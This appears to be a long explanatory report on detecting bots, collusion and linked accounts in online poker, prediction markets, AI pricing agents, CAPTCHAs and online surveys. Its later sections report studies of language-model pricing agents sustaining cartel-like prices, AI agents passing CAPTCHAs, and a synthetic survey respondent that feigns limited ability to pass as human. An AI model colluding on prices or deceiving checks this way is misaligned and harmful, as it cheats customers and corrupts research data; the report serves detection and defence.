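Leonard's own site had banned the account after less than a week of play. InternetUA's *Карти на стіл. Сотні гравців в онлайн-покер стали жертвами хакерської атаки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, appears to describe the same ban and says the site noticed an abnormally high share of wins and an unusual style of play. This is one of the few bans for which the public knows roughly what the evidence was, and it came long before anyone found the malware. InternetUA also says WIRED withheld the alleged cheat's name because nobody had charged the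 person with a crime.

Conneller reports that Americas Cardroom, by contrast, reviewed two million hands from its own tables, found no evidence of cheating and refused refunds, although some players questioned the result. A large review can easily miss a superuser if it averages in many hands where the superuser couldn't see an opponent's cards. Suppose the cheat watched an opponent's screen in 4,000 of the two million hands and won an extra 50 big blinds per 100 hands in those 4,000. The excess would be 3.5 standard errors within those hands, but only 0.16 across all two million. The review is therefore reassuring only if Americas Cardroom separately examined the hands in which the suspect faced a player with an infected computer.

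Outsiders also have a new tool for such checks. PokerNews' *New Open-Source Superuser Detection Software Released to the Public* (2026) reports that AceGuardian published code that analyses hands for signs of a superuser. AceGuardian supplies anti-cheating software to poker sites, and QuintAce markets it together with an AI coach for recreational players. Because the code is public, players can see how the tool works instead of trusting a site's word. A cheat can read the code too, and may learn how many deliberate mistakes it takes to stay under the threshold. Those mistakes lose money, however, which reduces the gain from cheating.

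### People who act on an AI's advice

Someone who asks an AI what to do and then does it by hand is in the same position as a poker player with a solver, because the typing, pointer movements and identity documents all belong to a real person. This matters when a survey is meant to collect people's own opinions, or when an exam or job test is meant to measure their own ability. Often it doesn't matter, as when a customer buys shoes that an AI recommended, because the shop has no reason to care.

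A survey organiser can't run anything like Regan's test, because there is no best answer to "How satisfied are you with your doctor?" The same is true of product reviews, forum posts and most application letters. Unusual fluency or detail doesn't prove that an answer came from an AI agent, because some people write well and others use AI to correct the grammar of their own opinions.

A computer can check the answers to a programming test, but the method also needs a reliable measure of what the applicant can do without help, which the employer usually lacks. The employer could give a second test under supervision and compare the two scores. Without that baseline, a high score could reflect either AI help or skill. Suppose that 10 percent of applicants use an AI, and that 90 percent of those applicants score above 95, compared with 2 percent of honest applicants. If the employer flagged every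 score above 95, it would flag 90 AI users and 18 honest people out of every 1,000 applicants. Five in six flags would be correct, but the 18 people falsely accused would be among those the employer most wants to hire.

Better models make this worse in any task where they match human experts. When AI answers were mediocre, an excellent answer suggested a skilled person. Now it could come from a skilled person or an AI, and honest people who learn from AI will increasingly answer like it, as poker students have come to play like solvers. In chess, superhuman play can still reveal cheating, but only if the player has a trusted rating, every move can be scored precisely and the player had help with enough moves.

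Query logs would be more direct evidence, as they are in poker. An AI company could in principle check whether someone submitted an exam question during the exam. But people use many AI services for private matters, so such checks would expose far more about them than a record of poker hands does. A model that runs on the user's own computer would also leave no log with any company.

The closest thing to a stolen card on a web page is text that software can read but people can't see. If a survey hides an instruction in the page's code and a respondent follows it, the answer reflects information an ordinary reader couldn't have had. This can catch an agent that reads the code or a person who pastes the whole page into a chatbot, but not someone who retypes the question into one. It can also wrongly flag a blind respondent whose screen reader speaks the hidden text aloud.

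## Collusion and linked accounts, at the table and in markets

A poker site can examine every account separately and still miss cheating between them. Partners can soft-play, which means holding back against each other, for example by checking strong hands that they would bet against a stranger. In chip dumping, one account loses to another on purpose, which can move money out of a stolen account or build up a partner's stack in a tournament. Partners can also share their cards, as users of WinHoldEm's team edition did. Humans can do all of this, but one program playing several seats can do it without sending messages between accounts.

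Each colluding account can look normal because most of its hands are against players other than its partner. Suppose A bets on the last card half the time against strangers but only 10 percent of the time against a partner, B. If one in 20 of these hands is against B, A's overall betting rate is 48 percent. After 1,000 hands, that is only 1.3 standard errors below 50 percent. But in the 50 hands against B, A bet about five times instead of 25, which is 5.7 standard deviations too few. The site can detect this only if it counts those 50 hands separately.

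Card sharing is harder to detect. A player who needs one more heart for a flush, with one shared card to come, normally has a 20 percent chance, because nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts. If a partner has folded two hearts, the chance drops to 7 in 44, or 16 percent, so a player who knows this will fold to some bets that others would call. A site can't infer anything from one such fold, but over many hands it can check whether the player folds more often when the partner holds hearts. This is the superuser test applied to a partner's cards instead of an opponent's.

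### Measuring who helps whom

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, built a collusion test that needs no list of known tricks. They based it on a feature of all collusion, that the partners' actions help each other at everyone else's expense. In one of their examples, a player raises after every raise by a partner, whatever the cards, to push the others out of the hand. Each raise is legal, so a check for illegal actions would not detect the collusion.

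The method needs an estimate *Vⱼ* of how much player *j* will win from any point in a hand. Mazrooei and colleagues based it on a fixed strategy that plays every seat for the rest of the hand. The effect of player *k* on player *j* is the total change in *j*'s expected winnings caused by *k*'s actions:

*C*(*j*, *k*) = Σ [*Vⱼ*(after the action) − *Vⱼ*(before the action)].

Suppose A has the better hand in a $40 pot, and A's expected winnings are $34 and B's are $6. If A folds, A's expected winnings drop to zero and B's rise to $40. The fold adds $34 to A's effect on B and subtracts $34 from A's effect on A. Because the calculation uses every player's hidden cards, the site can do it for every hand, but its customers usually can't.

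The paper's own example is a hand between three players:

| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Luck of the cards | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The published table lists C's effect on A as +2, but its totals are correct only with +1.) Every column adds up to zero, because whatever one player gains, the others lose. C won the hand because of good cards, but would still attract attention in a search for big winners. A's actions helped B, B's helped A, and both players' actions hurt C.

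Mazrooei and colleagues turned the table into two scores for each pair. The total impact score adds up the pair's effects on themselves and each other. For A and B that is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score measures favouritism, by comparing what each player does for the partner with the average effect on everyone else:

[*C*(*b*, *a*) − average *C*(others, *a*)] + [*C*(*a*, *b*) − average *C*(others, *b*)].

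For A and B, this is (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33. The other two pairs have negative scores on both measures:

| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | +12 | +33 |
| A and C | −10 | −14 |
| B and C | −14 | −19 |

One hand proves nothing, so the method averages the tables over all the hands that the same players shared.

### How well the scores work

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human games with identified colluders, so they tested the method on computer players. The game was a short version of three-player limit hold'em that ends after the first three shared cards. They used 14 programs, seven strong and seven weak, with two partners in each group of seven. Every possible trio played a million hands. When partners sat together, each played to maximise its own winnings plus 90 percent of the other's. Colluding gave them an average advantage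 of about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, roughly what a strong professional earns.

Each group also included two accidental colluders, which imitated poor players who help someone without meaning to. They always played as if the neighbour on one side were a partner, whoever it was.

The researchers ran each score with two different value functions, one based on a strong strategy and one on a middling strategy. Out of 91 pairs, the two real partnerships ranked as follows:

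| Score | With the strong strategy | With the middling strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total impact | 1st and 2nd | 1st and 4th |
| Marginal impact | 2nd and 3rd | 2nd and 3rd |

The strong partners won more than any other program, so a site could have found them by looking at profits. The weak partners lost about 1.2 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 1.5 for comparable honest programs. A site would hardly suspect a losing player, but the scores still identified the weak partners.

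Every pair that outranked a real partnership consisted of accidental colluders. Investigators can't use the scores to distinguish a secret agreement from a bad habit that happens to help someone, and Mazrooei and colleagues offer the method only to help them decide whom to look at first.

The method also needs a lot of data. The partners still finished in the top four when the researchers used only 100,000 hands per trio, but each pair sat in 12 trios and so shared 1.2 million hands. Mazrooei and colleagues cite a study in which professionals often played over 400,000 hands a year. At that rate, two professionals would have to play every hand at the same table for three years to share as many. Blatant chip dumping would show up much sooner because each hand moves more money. But the partners in the experiment colluded whenever they met, and careful people might do so only in large pots. The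 researchers think the method could also detect card sharing, but they didn't test it.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, instead measured how much one player's actions reveal about another's. The quantity is called mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))].

If two people play rock, paper, scissors and each choose the three options equally often, but always make the same choice as each other, each record looks random by itself but predicts the other perfectly. The mutual information between their choices is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. For independent players it is zero. Bonjour and colleagues found that the measure works in poker too. However, a site would need a baseline from honest players, because their actions are also related. For example, most people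 fold after someone else makes a huge raise.

### Links outside the cards

Regulators expect poker sites to keep the records that such tests need. The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)*, which apply in Great Britain, suggest recording who played at which table, every bet, and how much accounts won from and lost to each other. They also suggest looking for players who often share a table, especially from the same address. In its *Collusion and Cheating* standards, Ontario's regulator, AGCO, requires sites to log their detection work and give players a simple way to report collusion or suspected bots.

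A site can combine these records in an account graph, in which each account is a point and each shared device, payment method, address or habit is a line between two points. A line is weaker evidence when innocent people often share the same thing. Thousands of students may use one university network, and a couple may share a laptop, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for thirty accounts in different names that withdraw to one bank account.

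Schedules also need careful interpretation. If two players each start at a random minute within the same five-hour window every evening, they will start within a minute of each other about once in 150 evenings, so ten such starts in a month would be a striking coincidence. But a popular tournament at eight o'clock brings hundreds of strangers online in the same minute. Accounts that are never online together can also be suspicious, since one person may be switching between them.

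Links can connect people who have nothing to do with each other. If A once used the same hotel network as B, and B once borrowed C's laptop, a program that groups all connected accounts will put A and C together even if they have never met. A site can reduce this problem by ignoring links that many accounts share and by requiring two different kinds of link before it treats accounts as a group.

The graph and the collusion scores are most useful together. A site with 100,000 accounts has roughly 5 billion pairs of accounts, but perhaps only 50,000 of those pairs share a device or a payment method, which is few enough for the site to study the hands they played.

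### Wash trading on Polymarket

Financial markets generally allow automated trading, so an exchange gains little by showing that an account is a bot. It still has to know whether accounts that look separate are acting together. In a wash trade, for instance, the same owner may be both buyer and seller. The trade adds to the market's volume although nobody takes a risk. US law prohibits wash trading, whether a person or a program places the orders.

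The best recent example of how to look for it is *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study first released in November 2025. The study examined Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. They trade through wallets, which are accounts on a public blockchain that carry no legal name, and one person can open thousands. Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, but someone who owns two wallets can still trade between them.

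The researchers noticed that wash traders keep closing their positions to free up money for the next trade. Market makers, who constantly offer to buy and sell, also keep closing theirs, but they trade with anyone, while wash traders mostly trade with other wash traders.

Each wallet *i* therefore starts with a score *xᵢ*⁽⁰⁾ between 0 and 1, the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. The algorithm counts a position as closed when it has fallen by at least 99.5 percent from its peak. It then repeatedly updates every score to

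*xᵢ* = ½*xᵢ*⁽⁰⁾ + ½ Σ *bᵢⱼxⱼ*,

where *bᵢⱼ* is the share of wallet *i*'s volume that it traded with wallet *j*. Half the score reflects the wallet's own behaviour, and the other half reflects its trading partners' scores. On the Polymarket data, the scores settled after 12 rounds.

In an invented example, two wash-trading wallets close every position and trade only with each other, so both start with a score of 1 and stay there. A market maker also starts at 1, but trades only with ordinary customers who hold their shares to the end and start at 0. If those customers trade only with the market maker, the market maker's score settles at ⅔ and theirs at ⅓. If the wash traders did a tenth of their volume with those customers as a disguise, they would still score 0.94.

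The algorithm flags a trade when both wallets score above a threshold. For each market, it picks a threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that leaves as little trading as possible between the suspected wash traders and everyone else. If no threshold separates the two groups well enough, it flags nothing in that market.

Sirolly and colleagues applied this algorithm to all 67.7 million trades from November 2022 to October 2025 and flagged 24.2 percent of the shares traded. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by the following May, and was back at about 20 percent in early October 2025. Over the whole period, the algorithm flagged 45 percent of the volume in sports markets but only 3 percent in cryptocurrency markets.

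These percentages are based on the number of contracts traded, and many of those contracts were nearly worthless. In one market on the Romanian presidential election, people traded 326.5 million contracts for $2.6 million, and the algorithm flagged 98.5 percent of the volume. Someone can create high volume with little money by trading contracts worth a tenth of a cent back and forth.

### How far to trust the estimate

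Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check the result against, and the total depends on the threshold. The algorithm flags 18 percent of the volume with a fixed threshold of 0.99 and 29.2 percent with 0.9. Still, the scores are evidence of wash trading. At a threshold of 0.8 or higher, the algorithm finds essentially none before June 2024, and it would be odd if ordinary trading suddenly started to look like wash trading that month.

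The researchers also found evidence beyond what the algorithm had used. One network of 1,028 wallets traded 792 million shares and lost only $511 in total. Its money came from one wallet that sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours, and transfers between wallets linked the rest. The algorithm had flagged 99.9 percent of the trading inside this network.

Another group shows why looking at single accounts can mislead. Its 514 wallets had fantasy-style names, such as "Myrkos" and "Qorveth". The average wallet had won or lost about $17,000, so many would individually have looked like lucky or unlucky gamblers. Together they had gained $1,347 on $109 million of trading, nearly all of it with each other. Some pairs had taken opposite sides of a bet and waited for the result, so that one wallet won what the other lost, the same pattern that chip dumping produces in poker.

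The algorithm missed some groups completely. In one market, a wallet called "monasa" traded 6.7 million shares with a series of other wallets in a few hours, but kept at least 3,000 shares throughout. Because it didn't close its position, the algorithm flagged none of its trades. All 1,811 of the wallets it traded with had been created within 18 minutes of one another, which would have revealed the link between them. Sirolly and colleagues suggest including wallet creation times in the starting score. They also expect wash traders to change their habits if an exchange adopts the method.

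Polymarket charged no trading fees during the study and did not verify identities. In poker, the rake makes it expensive to pass money back and forth between accounts. With an uncapped 5 percent rake, two accounts that put all their money into every pot would lose half of it to the site in about 14 pots. Polymarket's wash traders were probably hoping for free tokens, which crypto companies often give to their most active users. Sirolly told Fortune (2025) that peaks in real trading follow news about the events, while peaks in wash trading are more likely to follow rumours about a token.

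### Rules for trading algorithms

Financial regulators allow automated trading but require someone to be accountable for it. The EU regulation RTS 6 requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, limit the orders they can send, monitor them in real time, keep records and be able to shut them off, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models.

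In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading, including the use of AI. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a trading firm remains solely responsible for an algorithm it gets from someone else. The firm must retest the algorithm after any material change, and its systems must be able to handle twice the volume of the previous six months. Macfarlanes, another law firm, notes that the briefing is not binding but shows how ESMA interprets the binding rules.

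US regulators have not gone as far on AI agents. Ren and colleagues report that the April 2026 guidance for banks on managing the risks of their models does not cover agentic AI. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned about agents that act beyond their user's authority.

Under these rules, regulators largely know which firm is responsible when an algorithm misbehaves, whereas poker sites and websites struggle to establish who is responsible. But RTS 6 places its duties on investment firms, not on private customers who let an AI agent trade. The rules also deal mainly with one firm at a time. Ren and colleagues point out that no single firm's records can show whether its agents are coordinating with a competitor's. They found no study that recorded such coordination in a live market.

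### Agents that keep prices high without being told to

Laboratory evidence suggests that agents can reach a cartel's prices without being told to collude. The usual benchmark is the competitive price, at which no seller can earn more by changing only its own price. If two sellers both charge more than that, each has an incentive to undercut the other, but whether undercutting is profitable depends on how the other seller responds.

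Suppose each seller earns 10 a month at the high price and 6 at the competitive price, and a seller who undercuts earns 15 once before both fall back to the competitive price for good. If a seller values next month's profit at *δ* times this month's, keeping the price high pays when

10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 15 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

that is, when *δ* is at least 5/9. Patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without ever talking to each other, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

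Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a model of this kind to decide what to test. They then had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, set prices repeatedly. The researchers neither told the agents to collude nor explained how demand worked. They varied the agents' patience by changing the time horizon over which the prompt asked them to maximise profit.

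| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion was fairly fragile when the agents had different goals or data, but a difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Pairing an agent with an older kind of learning algorithm left prices only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. Real sellers differ in many ways, so two identical agents are close to a worst case. But if many sellers buy the same pricing tool, they could end up with the same model and nearly the same instructions.

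Warning agents about collusion helps only a little. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages for high prices brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that set random prices worked best. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but pressure to act urgently could sustain it.

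High prices alone don't show that agents are enforcing an agreement. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price. Both versions used the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's next price was a response to the cut, apart from some noise in running the models. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has matched the cut in full. A seller maximizing only its current profit would lower its price by roughly 30 to 45 percent of the cut.

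Tran and Yu trained copies of a small model against two rivals. One rival copied the model's last price, and the other kept undercutting it. When the researchers paired each trained agent with itself, both kinds earned nearly the full profits of a cartel. But agents trained against the copier ignored a price cut, so cheating on them would have been profitable. Agents trained against the undercutter matched the cut in full and made cheating unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

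Among nine language models that set prices without such training, only one punished price cuts. Several others set high prices, probably because they were anchoring on the numbers in their prompts. Tran and Yu tested this by multiplying all amounts by ten, as if the currency had changed. That should not affect a real strategy, but Qwen3-8B's price moved from well above the monopoly level to roughly at it.

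The high price hurts customers either way, but the remedies differ. A regulator can break up collusion by making it harder for sellers to watch and punish each other. That doesn't help when agents overcharge because they misread the market. The test also requires copies of the agents, but someone investigating a live market from outside sees only the prices.

### Same model or same operator?

In 2010, ten PokerStars accounts played almost identically, which pointed to one operator because few people had a working bot, and those who wrote their own did not share it with strangers. Commercial bots already weakened that inference, since two buyers could run the same program with the same settings. The inference largely fails for AI agents because millions of unrelated people use the same few models, and their agents may click, write and trade alike.

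*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model may also make the same errors. If a thousand customers each ask such an agent to manage their savings, the agents may misread the same announcement and sell within the same minute. On a chart, this could look like a coordinated attack. It is unclear how often this would happen. Ren and colleagues cite simulations in which similar prompts led to correlated trading, but also Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did.

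A shared model is weak evidence that two accounts have the same operator, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one pair of accounts in 10,000 has a common operator, who always uses the same model for both, and 20 percent of all agents on the site use a particular model. If both accounts in a pair run that model, a common operator is at most five times as likely as before, or about one in 2,000. Suppose both accounts also received their money from the same private wallet, which is true of half the pairs with a common operator but only one in 100,000 pairs with separate operators. That multiplies the odds by another 50,000, making a common operator about 25 times as likely as separate operators.

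The classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues built would supply only the first of those two facts. To get further, a site has to look for similarities that the model doesn't explain:

| What the accounts share | Innocent explanation | What would point to one operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording, clicks or pauses | The same model and browser tool | The same unusual instruction, or a mistake found in no other user's agent |
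| Trades at the same moment | The same news | Repeated trades with each other that leave the group with no net position |
| A sudden change in behaviour | An update to the model | A change on a day when other users' agents stayed the same |
| Recent creation | A popular launch or promotion | Hundreds of accounts created within minutes and funded from one source |

The right comparison group is therefore unrelated users who run the same model for the same task. Two Claude agents will look very similar when compared with human customers, but they may be no more alike than any other two Claude agents. A site can build part of this comparison group itself by running the model with ordinary instructions and recording what it does.

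Private information can be even better evidence. Two copies of a model may react the same way to a public price, but they can't both react to something only one has seen. An exchange could check whether one account's trades depend on another's unpublished orders, much as a poker site checks whether a player folds more often when a partner holds the hearts the player needs. A survey company could give each respondent a slightly different version of a question. If one account's answer mentions a detail that only another account received, someone or something has passed it on.

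Accounts proven to share an operator may still be legitimate. An investment fund can run several accounts openly, and an assistant may book tickets for a whole family. The offence is usually hiding the connection where the rules require separate people, as when one owner trades with himself or fills in a survey 200 times. Similar phrasing in 200 survey answers may only mean that many respondents asked the same chatbot. If all 200 payments go to one account, that is much stronger evidence of a single operator.

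## Identity checks and CAPTCHAs

When several accounts appear to have one operator, a regulated poker site can look up who registered them. It must verify each customer's legal identity, a process known as KYC ("know your customer"), and it usually runs further checks when the customer deposits, plays and withdraws. Ontario sites also need to know which accounts belong to the same person to meet AGCO's requirement that they prevent players from playing against themselves or taking more than one seat at a table.

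### What each check proves

The details vary by site and country, but the main checks are similar:

| Check | Usual time | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity document, often with a face scan | Registration | A real person with that name took part in opening the account | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Proof of address | Registration or first withdrawal | The person has a link to that address | Where the person actually lives and plays |
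| Location | Before and during play | The device is probably somewhere the site may offer games | Who or what is using the device |
| Device | Login and play | The account is on a familiar computer, or on one that another account has used | Who or what is using the computer |
| Payment method | Deposit and withdrawal | The money comes from and goes to an account in the customer's name | Who ends up with the money |
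| Live or filmed session | After a suspicion | The person can play by hand that day | Who played the earlier hands |

GeoComply's *Online Poker Integrity Solutions*, a page advertising location and device checks, says that know-your-customer (KYC) checks show who someone claims to be, not what software they run while playing. Location checks can reveal links between accounts that identity documents don't show. Three or four accounts at one address might belong to roommates, but GeoComply describes a case in which 2,000 supposedly separate accounts were operating from the same spot.

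The company also claims to detect remote-desktop connections, which let one person control several computers, with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. That figure presumably measures errors in detecting the software. It doesn't measure how often the software's users are cheating, since an honest player may use it to reach a home computer from a hotel.

Of the checks in the table, only the live or filmed session shows who is playing. The site can compare play on camera with the account's history, but a short session is a small sample. At 280 hands an hour across four tables, two hours produce 560 hands, which gives a 25 percent VPIP a standard error of about 1.8 points. The site would notice if the player played 35 percent of hands, but not 27 percent. A competent player could pass even if a bot had played most of the earlier hands. Being filmed at home is also intrusive, so this check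 makes sense only for players the site already suspects.

### Rented and borrowed accounts

A person can pass every check at registration and then let someone else use the account, either as a favour to a friend or to a stranger for money. The documents are genuine and the name matches the bank account, so checking the documents again won't expose the arrangement. A face scan at login makes this harder, but it only proves that the account holder was present at that moment.

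People trade accounts outside poker too. Many researchers recruit survey respondents on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the psychologist Leib Litman found people buying and selling MTurk worker IDs on Facebook.

Identity checks are still useful to a poker site because they tie each account to a person who can lose something. If the site allows only one account per person, someone who wants 500 accounts has to find 500 people willing to lend their names, which the wash traders on Polymarket did not have to do.

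Bans also last longer when a site knows its customers' legal names. PokerStars told Mazur not to come back on another account, and a site with that information can enforce such a ban. Without it, a banned player may need only a new email address to return. If the account was rented, the ban falls on the lender, and the bot operator has to find another one. How much this hinders the operator depends on how easily accounts can be replaced.

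Verified payments make it easier to recover money. The site can seize whatever is still in the account, as it did with Mazur's balance, and it knows whom to pursue for the rest. Verified payments also make renting an account riskier for a bot operator, because winnings go to the bank account of the lender, who may keep them.

Most websites can't ask for this much. Few people would upload a passport to read a forum or make a small purchase, and a site that collected passports would have to protect them. Some credentials are meant to reduce these problems by proving that someone is a distinct person without revealing which one.

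### CAPTCHAs at the poker table

A CAPTCHA requires much less than an identity check. It tests whether a person or program can solve a puzzle at one moment, and doesn't cover anything that happens afterward.

Mazur saw only one or two CAPTCHAs on PokerStars. He guessed that the site used them sparingly because some honest players would miss or fail the puzzle, others would be annoyed enough to try a competitor, and the puzzle would remind customers that there may be bots at the table. He still recommended testing the busiest 5 percent of players more often, because he thought they would probably appreciate the protection.

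When something unusual appeared on the screen, such as a CAPTCHA, Mazur's bot made loud noises so that he could come and answer it himself. Passing the CAPTCHA therefore showed only that he was close enough to hear the bot.

A CAPTCHA can still help detect a bot that runs around the clock. If its owner can respond during 16 hours of the day, a CAPTCHA sent at a random time would go unanswered a third of the time. With five sent at random times, at least one would go unanswered 87 percent of the time (1 − (⅔)⁵). A person playing at four in the morning would be awake to answer. But this works only as long as the bot needs its owner to solve the puzzle.

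### How well AI agents solve CAPTCHAs

*Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) tested AI agents on interactive puzzles and found that the best agents performed far below human level. Models have improved a great deal since, but their scores depend heavily on the puzzles and the set-up.

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. They then added distracting content to the page, made some puzzles harder, or checked how the model had reached its answer. These were the three strongest models on clean pages:

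| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean page | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Distracting page | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder puzzles (five types) | 62% | 24% | 37% |
| Solving process also checked (eight types) | 24% | 45% | 26% |

For the process check, the page recorded clicks and drags and accepted a correct answer only if the actions that produced it looked valid. Without that check, Claude would have scored 88 percent on the same eight types. The signs this check relies on could disappear when a developer changes how the agent handles the mouse, as could the tool artefacts in the behavioural studies. Before using such a check, a site would also need to know how many people fail it.

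The same Claude model solved only 23.3 percent of the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles in tests for the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). A single pass rate for "AI" is therefore not very informative.

Training on CAPTCHAs greatly improves even a small model's ability to solve them. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 9 billion parameters and raised its score on 20 types of puzzle from 11.4 to 71.7 percent. Three commercial models scored between 49 and 69 percent, and people scored 94 percent. Before training, the small model submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts, so many of its failures had little to do with vision.

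Websites usually allow retries, which also raise an agent's chance of passing. After the first stage of training, the model solved 70.5 percent of the puzzles on a single attempt and 86 percent within five. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved 99.8 percent within five attempts, so some puzzles must have been consistently too hard for it. A site that offers a different puzzle after each failure may give the agent an easier one.

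On a live service, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, passed 92.6 percent of 500 sessions of Google's reCAPTCHA using free models.

New puzzles can restore some of people's advantage over AI. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional CAPTCHAs as largely solved and offers 125 spatial ones, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. Three of the researchers, who had not helped build the puzzles, solved 94.1 percent of them, taking 33 seconds on average. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9 percent.

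The gap is narrower than those figures suggest. With its reasoning effort turned up, GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2 percent on one version of the test, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6 percent at its lowest setting to 74.4 percent at its highest. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on their own puzzles, which raised its score from 1.6 to 33.1 percent. Websites need puzzles that a program can generate without limit, but those puzzles can also serve as unlimited training data.

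Even a 20-point gap between the pass rates of people and agents makes a puzzle a poor detector. Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 visitors are agents that perform like GPT-6 Astra, and the rest are people who perform like the three researchers. About 26 agents and 53 people would fail, so about two-thirds of the blocked visitors would be human. Requiring more correct answers catches more agents but also blocks more people. GPT-6 Astra solved all three versions of a puzzle 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent for the researchers.

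### What websites use instead

Google now relies less on puzzles. In April 2026 it made reCAPTCHA part of a larger service. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presents this service as a way to verify bots, people and AI agents. Website owners can set rules to allow or block visitors based on a risk score, the type of automation or the agent's identity. For example, a shop could let a known shopping agent browse but block it from checking out.

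Google engineer Amitabha Roy (2026) explains in *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet* that Fraud Defense scores visitors in the background because computer vision can now easily pick out traffic lights in CAPTCHA images. Some of its models quickly assess the current visit. Slower models analyse a visitor's reputation and behaviour over several sessions, and engineers use the results to train faster ones. Tracking visitors across sessions gives a website something closer to a poker site's long record of each player, except for first-time visitors and people who regularly clear their browser's data.

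If a visit looks suspicious, a website can display a QR code for a person to scan. Zhen describes the aim as making automated fraud "economically unviable", which is a more modest goal than making it impossible. A scan shows that someone with a suitable phone responded. The agent can continue browsing afterwards, so its owner may only have to pick up the phone, much as Mazur had to respond to his alarm. This works fairly well for an honest customer who wants an agent to do the shopping and leave only the purchase for them to approve.

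The check can also shut out real people. According to VPNCentral's *Google reCAPTCHA QR Checks Could Lock Out De-Googled Android Users*, Android phones need a recent version of Google Play Services for the mobile check. People who have removed Google's software from their phones may therefore fail it, and people without a smartphone would too.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

Online surveys are harder to protect from bots than poker or shopping sites. A respondent may spend ten minutes on a survey and never return, and the payment is often only a dollar or two. That leaves little behaviour to study and little money for checking identities. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that most research platforms ask for minimal proof that a participant is human.

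In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood tested what an AI agent could do under these conditions. Westwood built a "synthetic respondent" with two layers. One reads the survey page and enters the answers, and the other, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests), chooses them. For each survey, Westwood gave the model a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and state, along with a memory of its earlier answers. A general prompt of about 500 words told the model to answer as that person would, without instructions for particular questions.

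Westwood tested it on 20 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots, with 300 personas each. It passed 99.8 percent of the 6,000 trials. To avoid looking too clever, it also declined 97.7 percent of the time when he gave it tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution or writing code in the old language FORTRAN.

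The pass rate covers only the content of the answers. To save time, Westwood ran these experiments without the layer that types and moves the mouse. He demonstrated the whole process separately, but the 6,000 trials don't measure how often a survey site would have detected the simulated typing.

Westwood then estimated how many fake respondents it would take to change a poll. He used seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have reversed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. A one-point lead among 1,599 people is 16 people, so 16 extra answers for the other candidate would erase it.

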